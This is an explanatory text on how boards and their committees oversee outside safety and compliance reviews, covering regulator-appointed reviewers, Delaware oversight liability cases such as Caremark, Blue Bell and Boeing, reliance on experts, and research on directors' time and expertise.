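After the foreclosure review, American Banker quoted a proposal that regulators hire the consultants themselves. British law already allowed this. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets two regulators order a report on a financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy. These regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

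The regulator decides what the review covers. It can tell the firm to hire a reviewer it has nominated or approved. Since April 2013, it can also appoint the reviewer itself. The firm pays in both cases. If the firm does the hiring, the contract must require the reviewer to cooperate with the regulator and must allow the reviewer to tell the regulator about serious concerns that would otherwise be confidential. The firm's other advisers must help the reviewer.

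Regulators can use a section 166 review, which is not a punishment, to diagnose a suspected problem before deciding whether any rule has been broken. The committee's position depends on what the review covers. If it covers the firm's money-laundering checks, the committee may be able to discuss the findings much as it would with its own consultant. If it covers governance, the reviewer may interview the committee's members, read their minutes and criticise the committee itself.

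In 2014 the FCA commissioned Promontory's British arm to review how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory was still working on the review when New York acted against it over its American work. The report, finished in September 2016, found widespread mistreatment of customers. The FCA published only a summary, and in February 2018 a committee of Parliament published the full report. The FCA's control of the review had produced a critical report, but later that year the FCA said it could not discipline the managers involved because it did not regulate most of this lending.

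### Corporate monitors under American settlements

American prosecutors often settle criminal cases with companies. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises for a set period, often three years. Some agreements require a corporate monitor, who is an outsider and often a former prosecutor, to check whether the company is keeping those promises.

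The company usually proposes three candidates for monitor and names its favourite. The Justice Department interviews them and can reject them all. The company pays the monitor, who works for neither the company nor the government. The monitor examines the company's controls, recommends changes and reports to the department and usually to the board. The company must adopt each recommendation or propose another way to reach the same goal, and the monitor then returns to test the result.

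In May 2025 the head of the department's Criminal Division, Matthew Galeotti, issued a policy that made prosecutors less likely to require monitors, arguing that monitors can be expensive and can interfere with lawful business. Prosecutors must now consider the risk that the crime will recur, whether another regulator already oversees the company, and how well the company can test its own controls. The policy also caps monitors' hourly rates, requires a budget that prosecutors approve, and calls for regular meetings among the company, the monitor and the government. The department also ended some monitorships early in 2025, including those at the mining and trading company Glencore.

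Boeing's prosecution over the 737 MAX shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud and accept a monitor. A judge rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and overseeing the monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing agreed to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The judge dismissed the case in November, but wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

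The public seldom sees a monitor's reports. HSBC, a British bank, accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting failures in its money-laundering controls. When a customer later asked to see one of the monitor's reports, a judge ordered the release of an edited version, but an appeals court blocked the release in 2017.

### What remains for the committee

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can end the work | The committee's position |
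|---|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners | The regulator | The regulator | The examiners check its oversight; it follows up their findings |
| Consultant under an OCC order | The bank, unless the OCC objects | The OCC can order the bank to end it | It can act as client within terms the OCC accepts, and follows up the repairs |
| Section 166 review | The firm with the regulator's approval, or the regulator | Mainly the regulator | It can act as client if the firm hires the reviewer; the review may cover its own work |
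| American corporate monitor | The Justice Department, from the company's candidates | The Justice Department | The monitor may check its oversight; it follows up the repairs |

A committee that loses control of the review should still oversee the problem itself, partly because the regulator asks a narrower question. If an environmental agency ordered a review of the ammonia company's valves, the reviewer would probably not look at the alarms or at the company's other sites, so the committee would still need its own assurer for those.

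Following up on repairs is also harder if the committee ignored the original warnings. Its members may prefer a plan that blames junior staff and may be slow to ask why the warnings never reached the full board. After its 2012 settlement, HSBC created a board committee on financial crime that included both directors and outside specialists. The monitor still reported in 2015 that HSBC's progress was too slow.

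## What does the law expect of directors who receive an outside report?

Directors who ignore an outside report may have to answer for it in court. In the United States, the most important rules come from Delaware, the legal home of most large listed companies. Directors of Delaware companies owe their company a duty of care, which concerns how carefully they make decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. The duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight. Directors must try to learn about serious problems in the company and must respond to what they learn.

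Shareholders usually enforce this duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. Any money the directors or their insurers pay goes to the company, so people the company has injured must bring their own claims. Shareholders must normally ask the board to sue first. They can skip this step only by alleging specific facts that cast doubt on whether at least half of the directors could consider the request impartially, often because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Most oversight cases fail at this point. The Delaware oversight rulings described below all came before trial, and in the cases that went forward the judges assumed the allegations were true.

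### The two ways to breach the duty of oversight

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors needed no system for detecting wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, took a stricter view in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its lawyers had advised that its contracts were lawful, and its outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, had reported no material weakness in its controls. Allen thought the claim against the directors was weak and approved a settlement that gave shareholders very little. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for reporting compliance information to them.

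The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it:

- **Missing system.** The directors make no attempt to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- **Red flag.** The directors have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by disregarding a warning that the company is breaking the law.

The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Regulators had ordered the bank to hire an independent consultant, and it hired KPMG. KPMG's report showed that the board had approved policies, given staff responsibility for compliance and received regular reports. The court relied on KPMG's report when it dismissed the case. Mayer Brown (2019) explains that employees had performed badly, but no red flag had reached the directors.

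In both kinds of case, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. Delaware also lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders therefore have a strong reason to argue that directors knew about a danger and ignored it.

### What boards had heard before a disaster

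Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, used an outside laboratory to test for bacteria and an outside firm to audit its sanitation. In 2013 and 2014 managers received repeated positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium. In early 2015 Blue Bell's products caused an outbreak that killed three people. Before the outbreak, the board's minutes mentioned food safety only once, when a manager told the directors in September 2014 that the sanitation audit "went well".

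In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholder suit against Blue Bell's directors (Strine, 2019). A lower court had dismissed the suit, partly because the company used outside testers and managers reported regularly on operations. But the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Strine noted that directors usually win if they have a relevant committee, regular reports on the risk, or outside monitors and auditors whom the board uses. Blue Bell's outside audits did not protect its directors because managers decided what the board heard about them. The case later settled for $60 million.

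The drug developer Clovis Oncology had a reporting system. Its future depended heavily on an experimental lung cancer drug, which the board discussed regularly. Under the trial's rules, a tumour's response counted only if a later scan confirmed it, but managers publicised success rates that included unconfirmed responses. After the company disclosed the lower confirmed rates, its share price fell by about 70%. In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), the Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim that the directors had ignored red flags, because the directors had received reports showing that the publicised rates included unconfirmed responses.

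Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim over the two 737 MAX crashes. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), Judge Morgan Zurn found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the crashes. The directors had relied largely on managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The case against the directors settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to keep at least three directors with relevant aviation, engineering or safety experience.

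Delaware judges look more closely at risks that are "mission critical", or central to the company's business. An ice cream company cannot survive if its customers believe the product could kill them, so directors who never ask about food safety have difficulty claiming they tried to oversee it. Failing to ask about a minor product at a large conglomerate would be weaker evidence of bad faith.

### Why Boeing's directors won the next case

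Shareholders sued again after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024. By then, directors discussed safety at every board meeting, and the board's safety committee had met regularly since the crashes. Zurn (2026) dismissed the claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August 2026. The shareholders had spent 95 pages of their complaint on warnings from the board's own papers. Zurn regarded these as yellow flags, because they did not show that the company was clearly breaking the law or heading for serious harm that required the board to act.

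Some warnings concerned business risks, such as inexperienced workers and defective parts from suppliers. For example, Boeing's auditor, Deloitte, described workforce productivity in reports to the audit committee as a challenge to managers' financial estimates. Other warnings, such as reports of debris left in aircraft, were not shown to be connected to the missing bolts that caused the accident.

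The closest warning concerned workers who wrongly certified that they had completed manufacturing steps. Managers told directors in 2023 that the problem had remained steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no bad faith, because managers were investigating the causes, training staff and changing procedures. Delaware law does not make directors personally liable just because their response was too weak, even if a safety expert might reasonably think two years without progress called for more pressure from the board.

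Directors have less freedom when the law already requires a precaution. They may weigh cost against risk in ordinary business decisions, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law for profit. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), which followed a mine explosion that killed 29 people, a Delaware judge found it plausible that the coal company's leaders had done this. If regulations required the ammonia company to replace its faulty valves, its directors could not decide to pay fines instead.

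Directors' duty of oversight is harder to apply to a danger that no law covers. A Delaware judge wrote in 2022 that no case in the state had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine liability in an extreme case. The duty is therefore likely to be weakest in new industries with few safety rules.

### When directors may rely on an expert

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from employees, board committees and outside experts. When directors rely on an outside expert, they must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have selected the expert with reasonable care.

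The law allows managers to choose the expert on the company's behalf, but a committee can strengthen its protection by checking their choice. For the ammonia company's valves, it should ask whether the engineers have tested similar systems, what other work they do for the company, who set the scope of their review and whether managers denied them any access. Hiring a famous accounting firm would not help much if nobody on its team understood pressure valves.

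*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over an executive's pay at Disney, set out several ways to challenge this protection. Shareholders can show that the directors did not rely on the expert, relied in bad faith, or were responsible for a faulty choice of expert. They can also show that the directors missed an issue so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.

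Reliance must also match what the expert concluded. If engineers checked only the paperwork for a set of valves, their report would not support a belief that the valves open. A committee should therefore read the report's scope and limitations as well as its conclusion. The protection is less useful when the report is adverse, because directors who ignore its findings cannot claim to have relied on it.

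### English and Australian directors have to do more

Directors can be liable under English law without acting in bad faith. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, judged by what someone in their role should know and by any extra knowledge they have. The act has no equivalent of Delaware's section 141(e). Courts can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, and relying on a suitable expert can help to show this.

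The leading case on delegation is *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999). Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million. The bank's internal auditors had warned in 1994 that Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that settled the trades, but the bank did not separate the two jobs. The judge held that directors may delegate work and trust their staff to a reasonable extent, but must understand the business well enough to supervise them. The judge disqualified three former directors from running companies for four to six years because their incompetence made them unfit, although they had not taken part in the fraud.

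Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act protects directors who rely on experts, but requires them to assess the information independently. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro shopping centre groups had approved accounts that wrongly described about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers, the audit committee and the auditor, PwC, which had missed the errors. The judge held that each director had to read and understand the accounts, and that these directors knew about the debts and should have noticed the mistake.

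The court made formal findings against the non-executive directors but imposed no further penalty on them. The former chief executive paid A$30,000, and the judge disqualified the former finance chief for two years. The decision did not require directors to repeat the audit. On the same reasoning, a safety committee would not have to recalculate a dam's strength, but its members should notice if a report's safety factor is below a limit they already know.

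### Do frank reports put directors at greater risk?

Because Delaware shareholders must prove bad faith, a report describing a danger can become evidence against the directors who received it. A board that worries about this may ask for a narrower review or prefer an assurer who writes mildly. Managers may also give bad news orally or leave out details. Outside Delaware's oversight cases, a frank report can help prove that a company knew its product was dangerous or that its public statements were false. Federal judges have let investors' claims that Boeing misled them go forward, even though Zurn dismissed the oversight case.

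The second Boeing decision gives this argument some support. In 2022 and 2023 directors learned that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. Zurn held that the letters and notices were not red flags about missing records of removed parts, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the board knew the exact subject of the letters. The case against the directors could have been stronger if they had read more detailed reports and done nothing.

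The usual view is that directors cannot protect themselves by arranging not to hear about problems. Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, received nine letters from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its inspections between 2016 and its bankruptcy in 2021. In 2016 its chief executive suggested adding a slide about an FDA inspection to a board presentation. The chief scientific officer disagreed, and neither told the board about the inspection. The directors first discussed the problems more than a year later.

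Teligent also hired outside consultants, but the complaint alleges that the board never invited one of them, The Weinberg Group, to a meeting or supervised its work. McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, allowed the case against the directors to continue. According to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, she dismissed the red-flag claim because the allegations suggested that the board did not fully understand the FDA's findings. But she held that letting managers decide whether and when to report on compliance did not meet the board's minimum duty. In August 2026, in the same case, McCormick (2026) refused to let the directors seek summary judgment on whether they had a reporting system. They may still argue that part of the case was filed too late.

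Directors can also protect themselves by responding to a report. Suppose that outside engineers test 40 valves at the ammonia company and find that 12 do not open at the pressure the law requires. The directors' position after a fatal release would depend on what they had done before it:

| Before the release | Directors' likely position in Delaware |
|---|---|
| The board had no arrangement for hearing about valve safety, and managers kept the report to themselves | Exposed to a missing-system claim |
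| The safety committee read the report and did nothing | Exposed to a strong red-flag claim |
| The committee set a deadline for repairs and pressed managers to meet it, but the release came first | Probably protected, even if the deadline was too generous |

Nelles, Traps and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Boeing case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. They recommend clear committee mandates, ways to escalate problems and records of how the board followed up on them. Their firm represents Boeing and was on the winning side, but Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) gives much the same advice.

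This only partly answers the discouragement argument. Delaware law punishes a board that has no system, but it does not require the board to hire outside engineers or choose the most candid ones. Regular reports from managers may be enough. A cautious board could meet the minimum and still avoid an outside review that might reveal more serious problems. It is hard to know how often this happens, because there is no record of reviews that were never commissioned.

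A board can set itself a higher standard in a committee's charter, but it must then follow that charter. In *Board Committee Charters and ESG Accountability*, Fairfax (2022) studied committees that oversee environmental and social issues at 50 large companies and found that some companies' websites did not match their charters. She argues that gaps between what a company says publicly and what its board oversees may increase directors' legal risk.

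### Legal privilege

Companies sometimes have their lawyers hire the reviewer to try to keep the report secret. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and can cover an expert who helps a lawyer give that advice. A related rule protects documents prepared because of expected lawsuits. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a company cannot make a faulty valve secret by describing it in a lawyer's memo.

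A routine safety review usually has a business purpose, so having a lawyer commission it may not keep it from being disclosed in a lawsuit. After a large data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers hire the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one without the lawsuits. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

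Privilege also has drawbacks for the committee. Sharing a protected report with a regulator or neighbours can end the protection, and directors who want to defend themselves by citing the report may have to disclose it. A company can avoid some of these problems by commissioning the safety review as ordinary business and asking lawyers for separate advice on its legal consequences.

Some American governments have tried to make companies less afraid of frank reports. Texas and several other states protect certain environmental or safety audits from use in court. The federal Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find violations themselves, report them quickly and correct them. These policies encourage companies to look for problems, but keeping an audit secret also makes it harder for injured people to learn what the company knew.

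### What shareholders can see after 2025

Delaware shareholders can inspect certain company records under section 220 of the corporation law if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The Blue Bell and Boeing complaints both relied on such records. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that Zurn refused to let the Boeing shareholders strengthen their complaint with evidence from parallel lawsuits, so they had to rely on what they obtained through section 220.

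In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can normally inspect, mainly to formal documents such as board and committee minutes and materials given to directors in connection with actions they took. Shareholders must describe the records they want with reasonable precision and show that those records relate specifically to their purpose. To get other records, such as emails, they generally need a compelling reason and clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. Different rules apply if the company lacks certain basic records, such as minutes.

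An outside safety report that led a committee to order repairs should normally be on the list. If the committee received the report but took no action, the company might argue that the report is not on the list. Shareholders would then have to rely on the minutes, which may say only that the committee discussed safety. The change could also hide managers' decisions to withhold information. The Teligent emails came to light because a bankruptcy administrator had taken over the company's claims and could read all its records. Ordinary shareholders would have found them much harder to get.

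Incomplete records can still hurt directors. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) reports that in the first Boeing case Zurn inferred that information helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from the company's documents. A committee that questions an assurer closely should therefore record its questions, the answers and any action it orders.

### Public benefit corporations

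A Delaware public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it must promote. The frontier AI developer Anthropic is one, and its competitor OpenAI reorganised its business as one in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter.

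In the first section's ammonia example, the new valves would cost the shareholders more than they saved. Directors of an ordinary company could often justify the purchase as protecting the company's long-term value. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also justify it by its benefit to the neighbours, and they would have to weigh that benefit before refusing.

The neighbours could not enforce this duty, since under Delaware law the directors owe them no duty on account of their interests. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the 2% threshold would be about $2 billion. The law also treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person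 of sound judgement could have approved.

Every two years the company must tell its shareholders how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The law does not require the company to publish this statement or have an outsider check it, but the company's charter or bylaws can require both.

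## How much time and expertise can directors bring?

Directors are legally expected to read outside reports and respond to them, but independent directors work part time. Many have another job or sit on other boards, and few have trained in safety reviewers' fields. Company filings show how often committees meet, but researchers mostly have to ask directors about their hours and skills.

### Hours, meetings and other boards

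In the 2024 *Director Pulse Survey* by Spencer Stuart, a search firm that recruits directors, public company directors reported spending an average of 242 hours a year on board duties, compared with 148 for private company directors. Seventy percent of respondents said their hours had increased.

These figures are rough. In what appears to be an earlier round of Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey*, public company directors reported 321 hours on their most complex board, including preparation and travel. Most directors said that their work had grown, so the 79-hour fall between rounds probably reflects differences in who was asked or what was counted. Most people surveyed by Egon Zehnder, another search firm, estimated that one board seat takes 20 to 40 days a year, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day.

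A director who spends 242 hours a year on the company works about six full weeks for it, as much as the manager of the ammonia site works by the middle of February.

Audit committees in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, met 8.1 times on average, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index*. The median was eight, and the range was 3 to 36. Companies must disclose the number of meetings but not their length, so readers can't work out a committee's total meeting time from public filings.

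The average number of audit committee meetings has fallen from 8.8 in 2015. But NC State ERM Initiative's *Audit Committee Member Survey* reports that about 280 members surveyed during the financial crisis, in late 2008 and early 2009, thought better oversight would require more frequent meetings, both formal and informal.

Audit committees of financial companies averaged 9.7 meetings in 2025, compared with 6.8 at energy companies and 6.6 at utilities. A separate committee handled environment, health and safety at 43% of energy companies and 45% of utilities, compared with 15% of companies in the whole index and 1% of information technology companies.

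Spencer Stuart found that independent directors in the index sat on an average of 2.1 public company boards, including the index company's own. Some 39% had one seat, 35% had two, 21% had three and 6% had four. None had five, down from 89 directors a decade earlier. If the 242 hours cover a single board, a director with four seats would spend about 970 hours a year on board work, roughly half a full-time job, not counting any private companies or charities.

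Most large companies now limit how many outside board seats their directors can hold. About 44% of S&P 500 boards also limit how many other audit committees their members can join, almost always to two. Of the directors who joined S&P 500 boards in 2026, 54% were retired, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026). Retired directors have more time, though their technical knowledge may be out of date.

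### Nine more subjects

Boards keep giving audit committees work beyond the accounts and the external audit. The *Audit Committee Practices Report 2025* (2025), by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, drew on 237 responses. According to the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), 86% of respondents served on public company boards and 72% on boards of companies worth more than $2 billion.

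Besides financial reporting and internal controls, Accounting Today's *Audit committees eye cybersecurity, risk management* lists nine subjects that respondents named as priorities:

- cybersecurity
- enterprise risk management, the company-wide process for finding and handling risks
- finance and internal audit staff
- compliance with laws and regulations
- changes to the finance department's systems
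- environmental and social reporting
- AI governance
- risks from suppliers and other third parties
- data privacy

Half ranked cybersecurity first, and 71% had it on their agenda every quarter.

Suppose the ammonia company's audit committee holds eight three-hour meetings a year. In each, the accounts take 60 minutes, the external auditor 30, internal audit 30 and private sessions 20. That leaves 40 minutes a meeting, or 320 minutes a year. If the committee oversaw all nine extra subjects, each would get about 36 minutes a year. Members would also read more at home, but they can question managers and reviewers as a group only in the meetings.

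Smaller companies have fewer committees to share the work. Nearly half of the Russell 3000, an index of most listed American companies, had three committees or fewer in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). These are usually the required committees for audit, pay and nominations, so a new technical risk will probably go to the audit committee or the full board.

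The 2026 surveys suggest that expertise worries directors at least as much as time. In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, which surveyed close to 250 audit committee chairs and members, 82% called their oversight of AI emerging or limited, and 70% named technology as the skill their committee most needed. Audit partners see the same gap. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means* (2026), 57% of them named AI governance as one of committees' biggest challenges, ahead of cybersecurity at 51%.

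Committees may also lack useful information, and more hours would not help much without it. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), with 192 respondents, 92% of them independent directors, describes a gap between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. In a 2009 survey recorded by the NC State ERM Initiative, audit committee members said they were least effective on technology and other major risks, where their information was also poor.

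### The financial expert, and no equivalent for safety

Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to make public companies disclose whether their audit committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if not, why not. A company without an expert can therefore comply by explaining why, although investors may object.

The SEC's 2003 rule requires five things of an expert:

1. An understanding of accounting principles and financial statements.
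2. The ability to judge how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves.
3. Experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's, or of actively supervising people who do.
4. An understanding of internal controls over financial reporting.
5. An understanding of what an audit committee does.

The SEC first proposed a narrower definition of "audit committee financial expert" that favoured accountants. Companies complained that too few people would qualify, and the final rule also covered people who had supervised accountants or assessed companies' performance. A former chief executive can therefore qualify without having kept or audited accounts. The board decides who meets the definition. To avoid deterring candidates, the SEC also specified that the label does not add to a director's legal duties or liability.

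Financial experts are now common on the boards of S&P 500 companies, which identify 29% of their directors as such, or about three on an average board of 10.7 people. About 59% of audit committee chairs have a financial background.

No general American rule requires a company to have an engineer or safety specialist on its board, or to tell investors that it has none. Bank risk committees are a partial exception, because Regulation YY requires one member with experience managing risk. In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the proposal in 2023, after critics argued that directors with broad experience can oversee cybersecurity without being specialists and that the rule would push companies to recruit from a small pool.

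Boards do not make up for the missing rule by recruiting experts. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, 71% said their boards needed stronger AI skills. But 81% considered a candidate's cultural fit very important, and only 27% said the same of specialised expertise. Under the British standard, committees are not to choose an auditor for cultural fit, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the directors who question the auditor.

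### Does an expert on the committee help?

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. They measured each company's abnormal return, the share price movement not explained by the wider market, over the three days around the announcement. Shares rose on average when the new member had accounting expertise, but did not react when the member had other financial expertise that qualified only under the SEC's broader definition. The gain was concentrated in companies that already had relatively strong governance, perhaps because an expert can do little if the rest of the board ignores her.

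Share prices reflect what investors expect of a new director, which may differ from what she achieves. Later research examined the accounts themselves. Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Audit Committee Industry Expertise on Monitoring the Financial Reporting Process*, found better financial reporting where committee members combined accounting expertise with experience in the company's industry. Their measures included restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. This supports the idea that a committee needs knowledge of the business as well as of the accounting rules.

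*How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* reports that committee members who were certified public accountants described less extensive oversight of controls, while members with internal audit experience described more. The paper calls this analysis exploratory. Accountants may need fewer questions to reach the same understanding, or they may trust familiar procedures too readily.

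Directors' expertise may not protect people outside the company, even when it helps them understand the risks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. The researchers concluded that the experts had probably supported the extra risk because it was good for shareholders at the time. A process engineer on the ammonia company's board could vote against the new valves for the same reason.

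### Are busy directors worse at the job?

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied about 500 large American companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more board seats. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, had market values about 4% lower relative to book value, and were less likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor results. Their share prices tended to rise when a busy director left.

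These correlations may have other causes. Companies in trouble may struggle to attract directors with time to spare, or successful directors may hold seats at large companies that differ from others in many ways. In *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003) examined more than 3,000 companies and found no sign that directors with several seats avoided committee work or that their companies faced more securities fraud lawsuits.

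Two later studies used events that changed directors' workloads for reasons unrelated to the company under study. *Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) examined directors who had to take on more committee work at one company because a colleague there had died. Share prices fell at the other companies where these directors served. *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Hauser, 2018) examined directors who lost a seat when a merger abolished one of their boards. The companies where they still served became more profitable, and the directors became more likely to join committees there. Together, these two studies are stronger evidence that busyness itself does harm than the 2006 study is.

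The harm from having busy directors probably depends on what a board needs. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, found that busy directors were associated with higher value at newly listed companies, which benefit from their contacts and advice. A safety committee mainly needs people to monitor and question managers, which takes time.

### When oversight is real and when it is ceremony

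Directors' hours and qualifications do not show what happens in committee meetings. *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), by Mark Beasley, Joseph Carcello, Dana Hermanson and Terry Neal, compares interviews with 42 audit committee members of American public companies against two theories. In agency theory, shareholders need someone to check managers, and the committee does this. In institutional theory, organisations adopt structures partly to look legitimate, so a committee may hold meetings and sign documents without affecting anything.

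Many members said they worked hard at monitoring and would refuse to join a committee that existed for show. But Beasley and colleagues found signs of both real monitoring and ceremony in all six parts of the committee's work that the interviews covered, so neither theory explained that work by itself. The same committee could be thorough in one area and treat another as a formality.

The study probably makes committees look better than they are. People who agree to a long interview about oversight may take it more seriously than those who decline, and few directors would call their own work ceremonial.

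Similarly, in the more substantive examples from the internal control study mentioned above, committee members did extensive work on their own initiative, while in the more ceremonial ones they did little and reacted to what others brought them. The committees in the study spent the least time on how information moves through the company and on controls over revenue, an area where companies have often committed fraud.

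At the ammonia company, a ceremonial safety committee could produce much the same minutes as one doing real work. The ceremonial committee might receive 200 pages two days before a meeting, hear a manager summarise the engineers' report and record that it had noted the findings. The working committee would choose some topics itself, question the engineers directly and send back a repair plan that had no deadline.

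Oversight can start to become ceremonial when the board chooses its members. *The Governance Committee Process for U.S. Publicly Traded Firms*, also an interview study, identified threats to the work of the committees that nominate directors and evaluate boards. These include heavy involvement by the chief executive, lawyers' fear of litigation and board cultures that do not support formal training for directors. A chief executive who helps choose the safety committee can fill it with people who are unlikely to ask hard questions.

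### What the remedies cost

Boards that lack expertise often ask managers to teach them. Of 69 respondents in Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, 77% said their boards had used management briefings in the previous six months to improve their understanding of AI, while only 26% said their boards had heard from outside experts. Management briefings are cheap, but they leave directors dependent on managers.

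The table lists five other remedies for the ammonia company. The director's pay is the 2025 average at S&P 500 companies with revenue below $2.5 billion. The other prices are assumptions.

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist director | About $293,000 | No member can challenge an engineer's answer |
| Paid technical adviser | $100,000 (25 days at $4,000) | Members cannot tell which findings matter most |
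| Two engineers on the committee's own staff | $500,000 | Nobody follows up between meetings |
| One more hour of private session at each of eight meetings | 32 hours of four members' time | Reviewers and staff have too little time to speak freely |
| Second opinion on one disputed calculation | $60,000 | The first reviewer may be wrong or lenient |

All five together would cost less than $1 million a year in fees and pay, compared with $5 million a year for the new valves in the first section. Each also has a drawback that does not appear in the budget.

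A specialist director takes one of about ten seats and must also be able to discuss pay, strategy and acquisitions. The other committee members may defer to her on all technical questions, and the committee will then miss whatever she misses. Independent specialists are hard to find, because people who understand ammonia storage have usually worked for the company, its suppliers or its rivals, and American antitrust law restricts directors from serving competing companies at the same time.

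Advisers avoid most of these problems and can be replaced quickly when the subject changes. But they have no vote, usually see only what the committee asks them to review, and may soften their advice to keep the contract. Unlike an audit committee, a safety committee usually needs a clause in its charter to hire advisers at the company's expense.

A committee's own staff could read the engineers' working papers and check whether repairs had been made throughout the year, but few boards have such staff. Staff engineers who expect to return to a job in the company may hesitate to criticise their future boss, so the committee would have to control their pay and promotion. Managers may also treat the staff as a rival safety department and stop volunteering information.

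Private sessions cost almost nothing, but members are short of time. Eight more hours would add about 3% to a director's 242 hours a year. Members also need to know what to ask, and many would benefit if the adviser drafted questions beforehand.

A second opinion is most useful on a narrow question, such as whether a lower safety factor is acceptable. Managers who dislike a finding may commission a second review hoping for a milder one, so the committee should choose the second reviewer and read both reports. A second review may also delay repairs for months while the experts argue, so the committee should decide beforehand what the site must do in the meantime.

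### Who judges the adviser?

Directors can rely on an expert to judge whether a valve is safe, but they still have to judge whether that expert is competent and honest. If they hire a second expert to check the first, they have to judge the second one too.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence available to someone who cannot judge the subject directly: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thought track records could be especially useful, because a novice can sometimes check whether a prediction came true.

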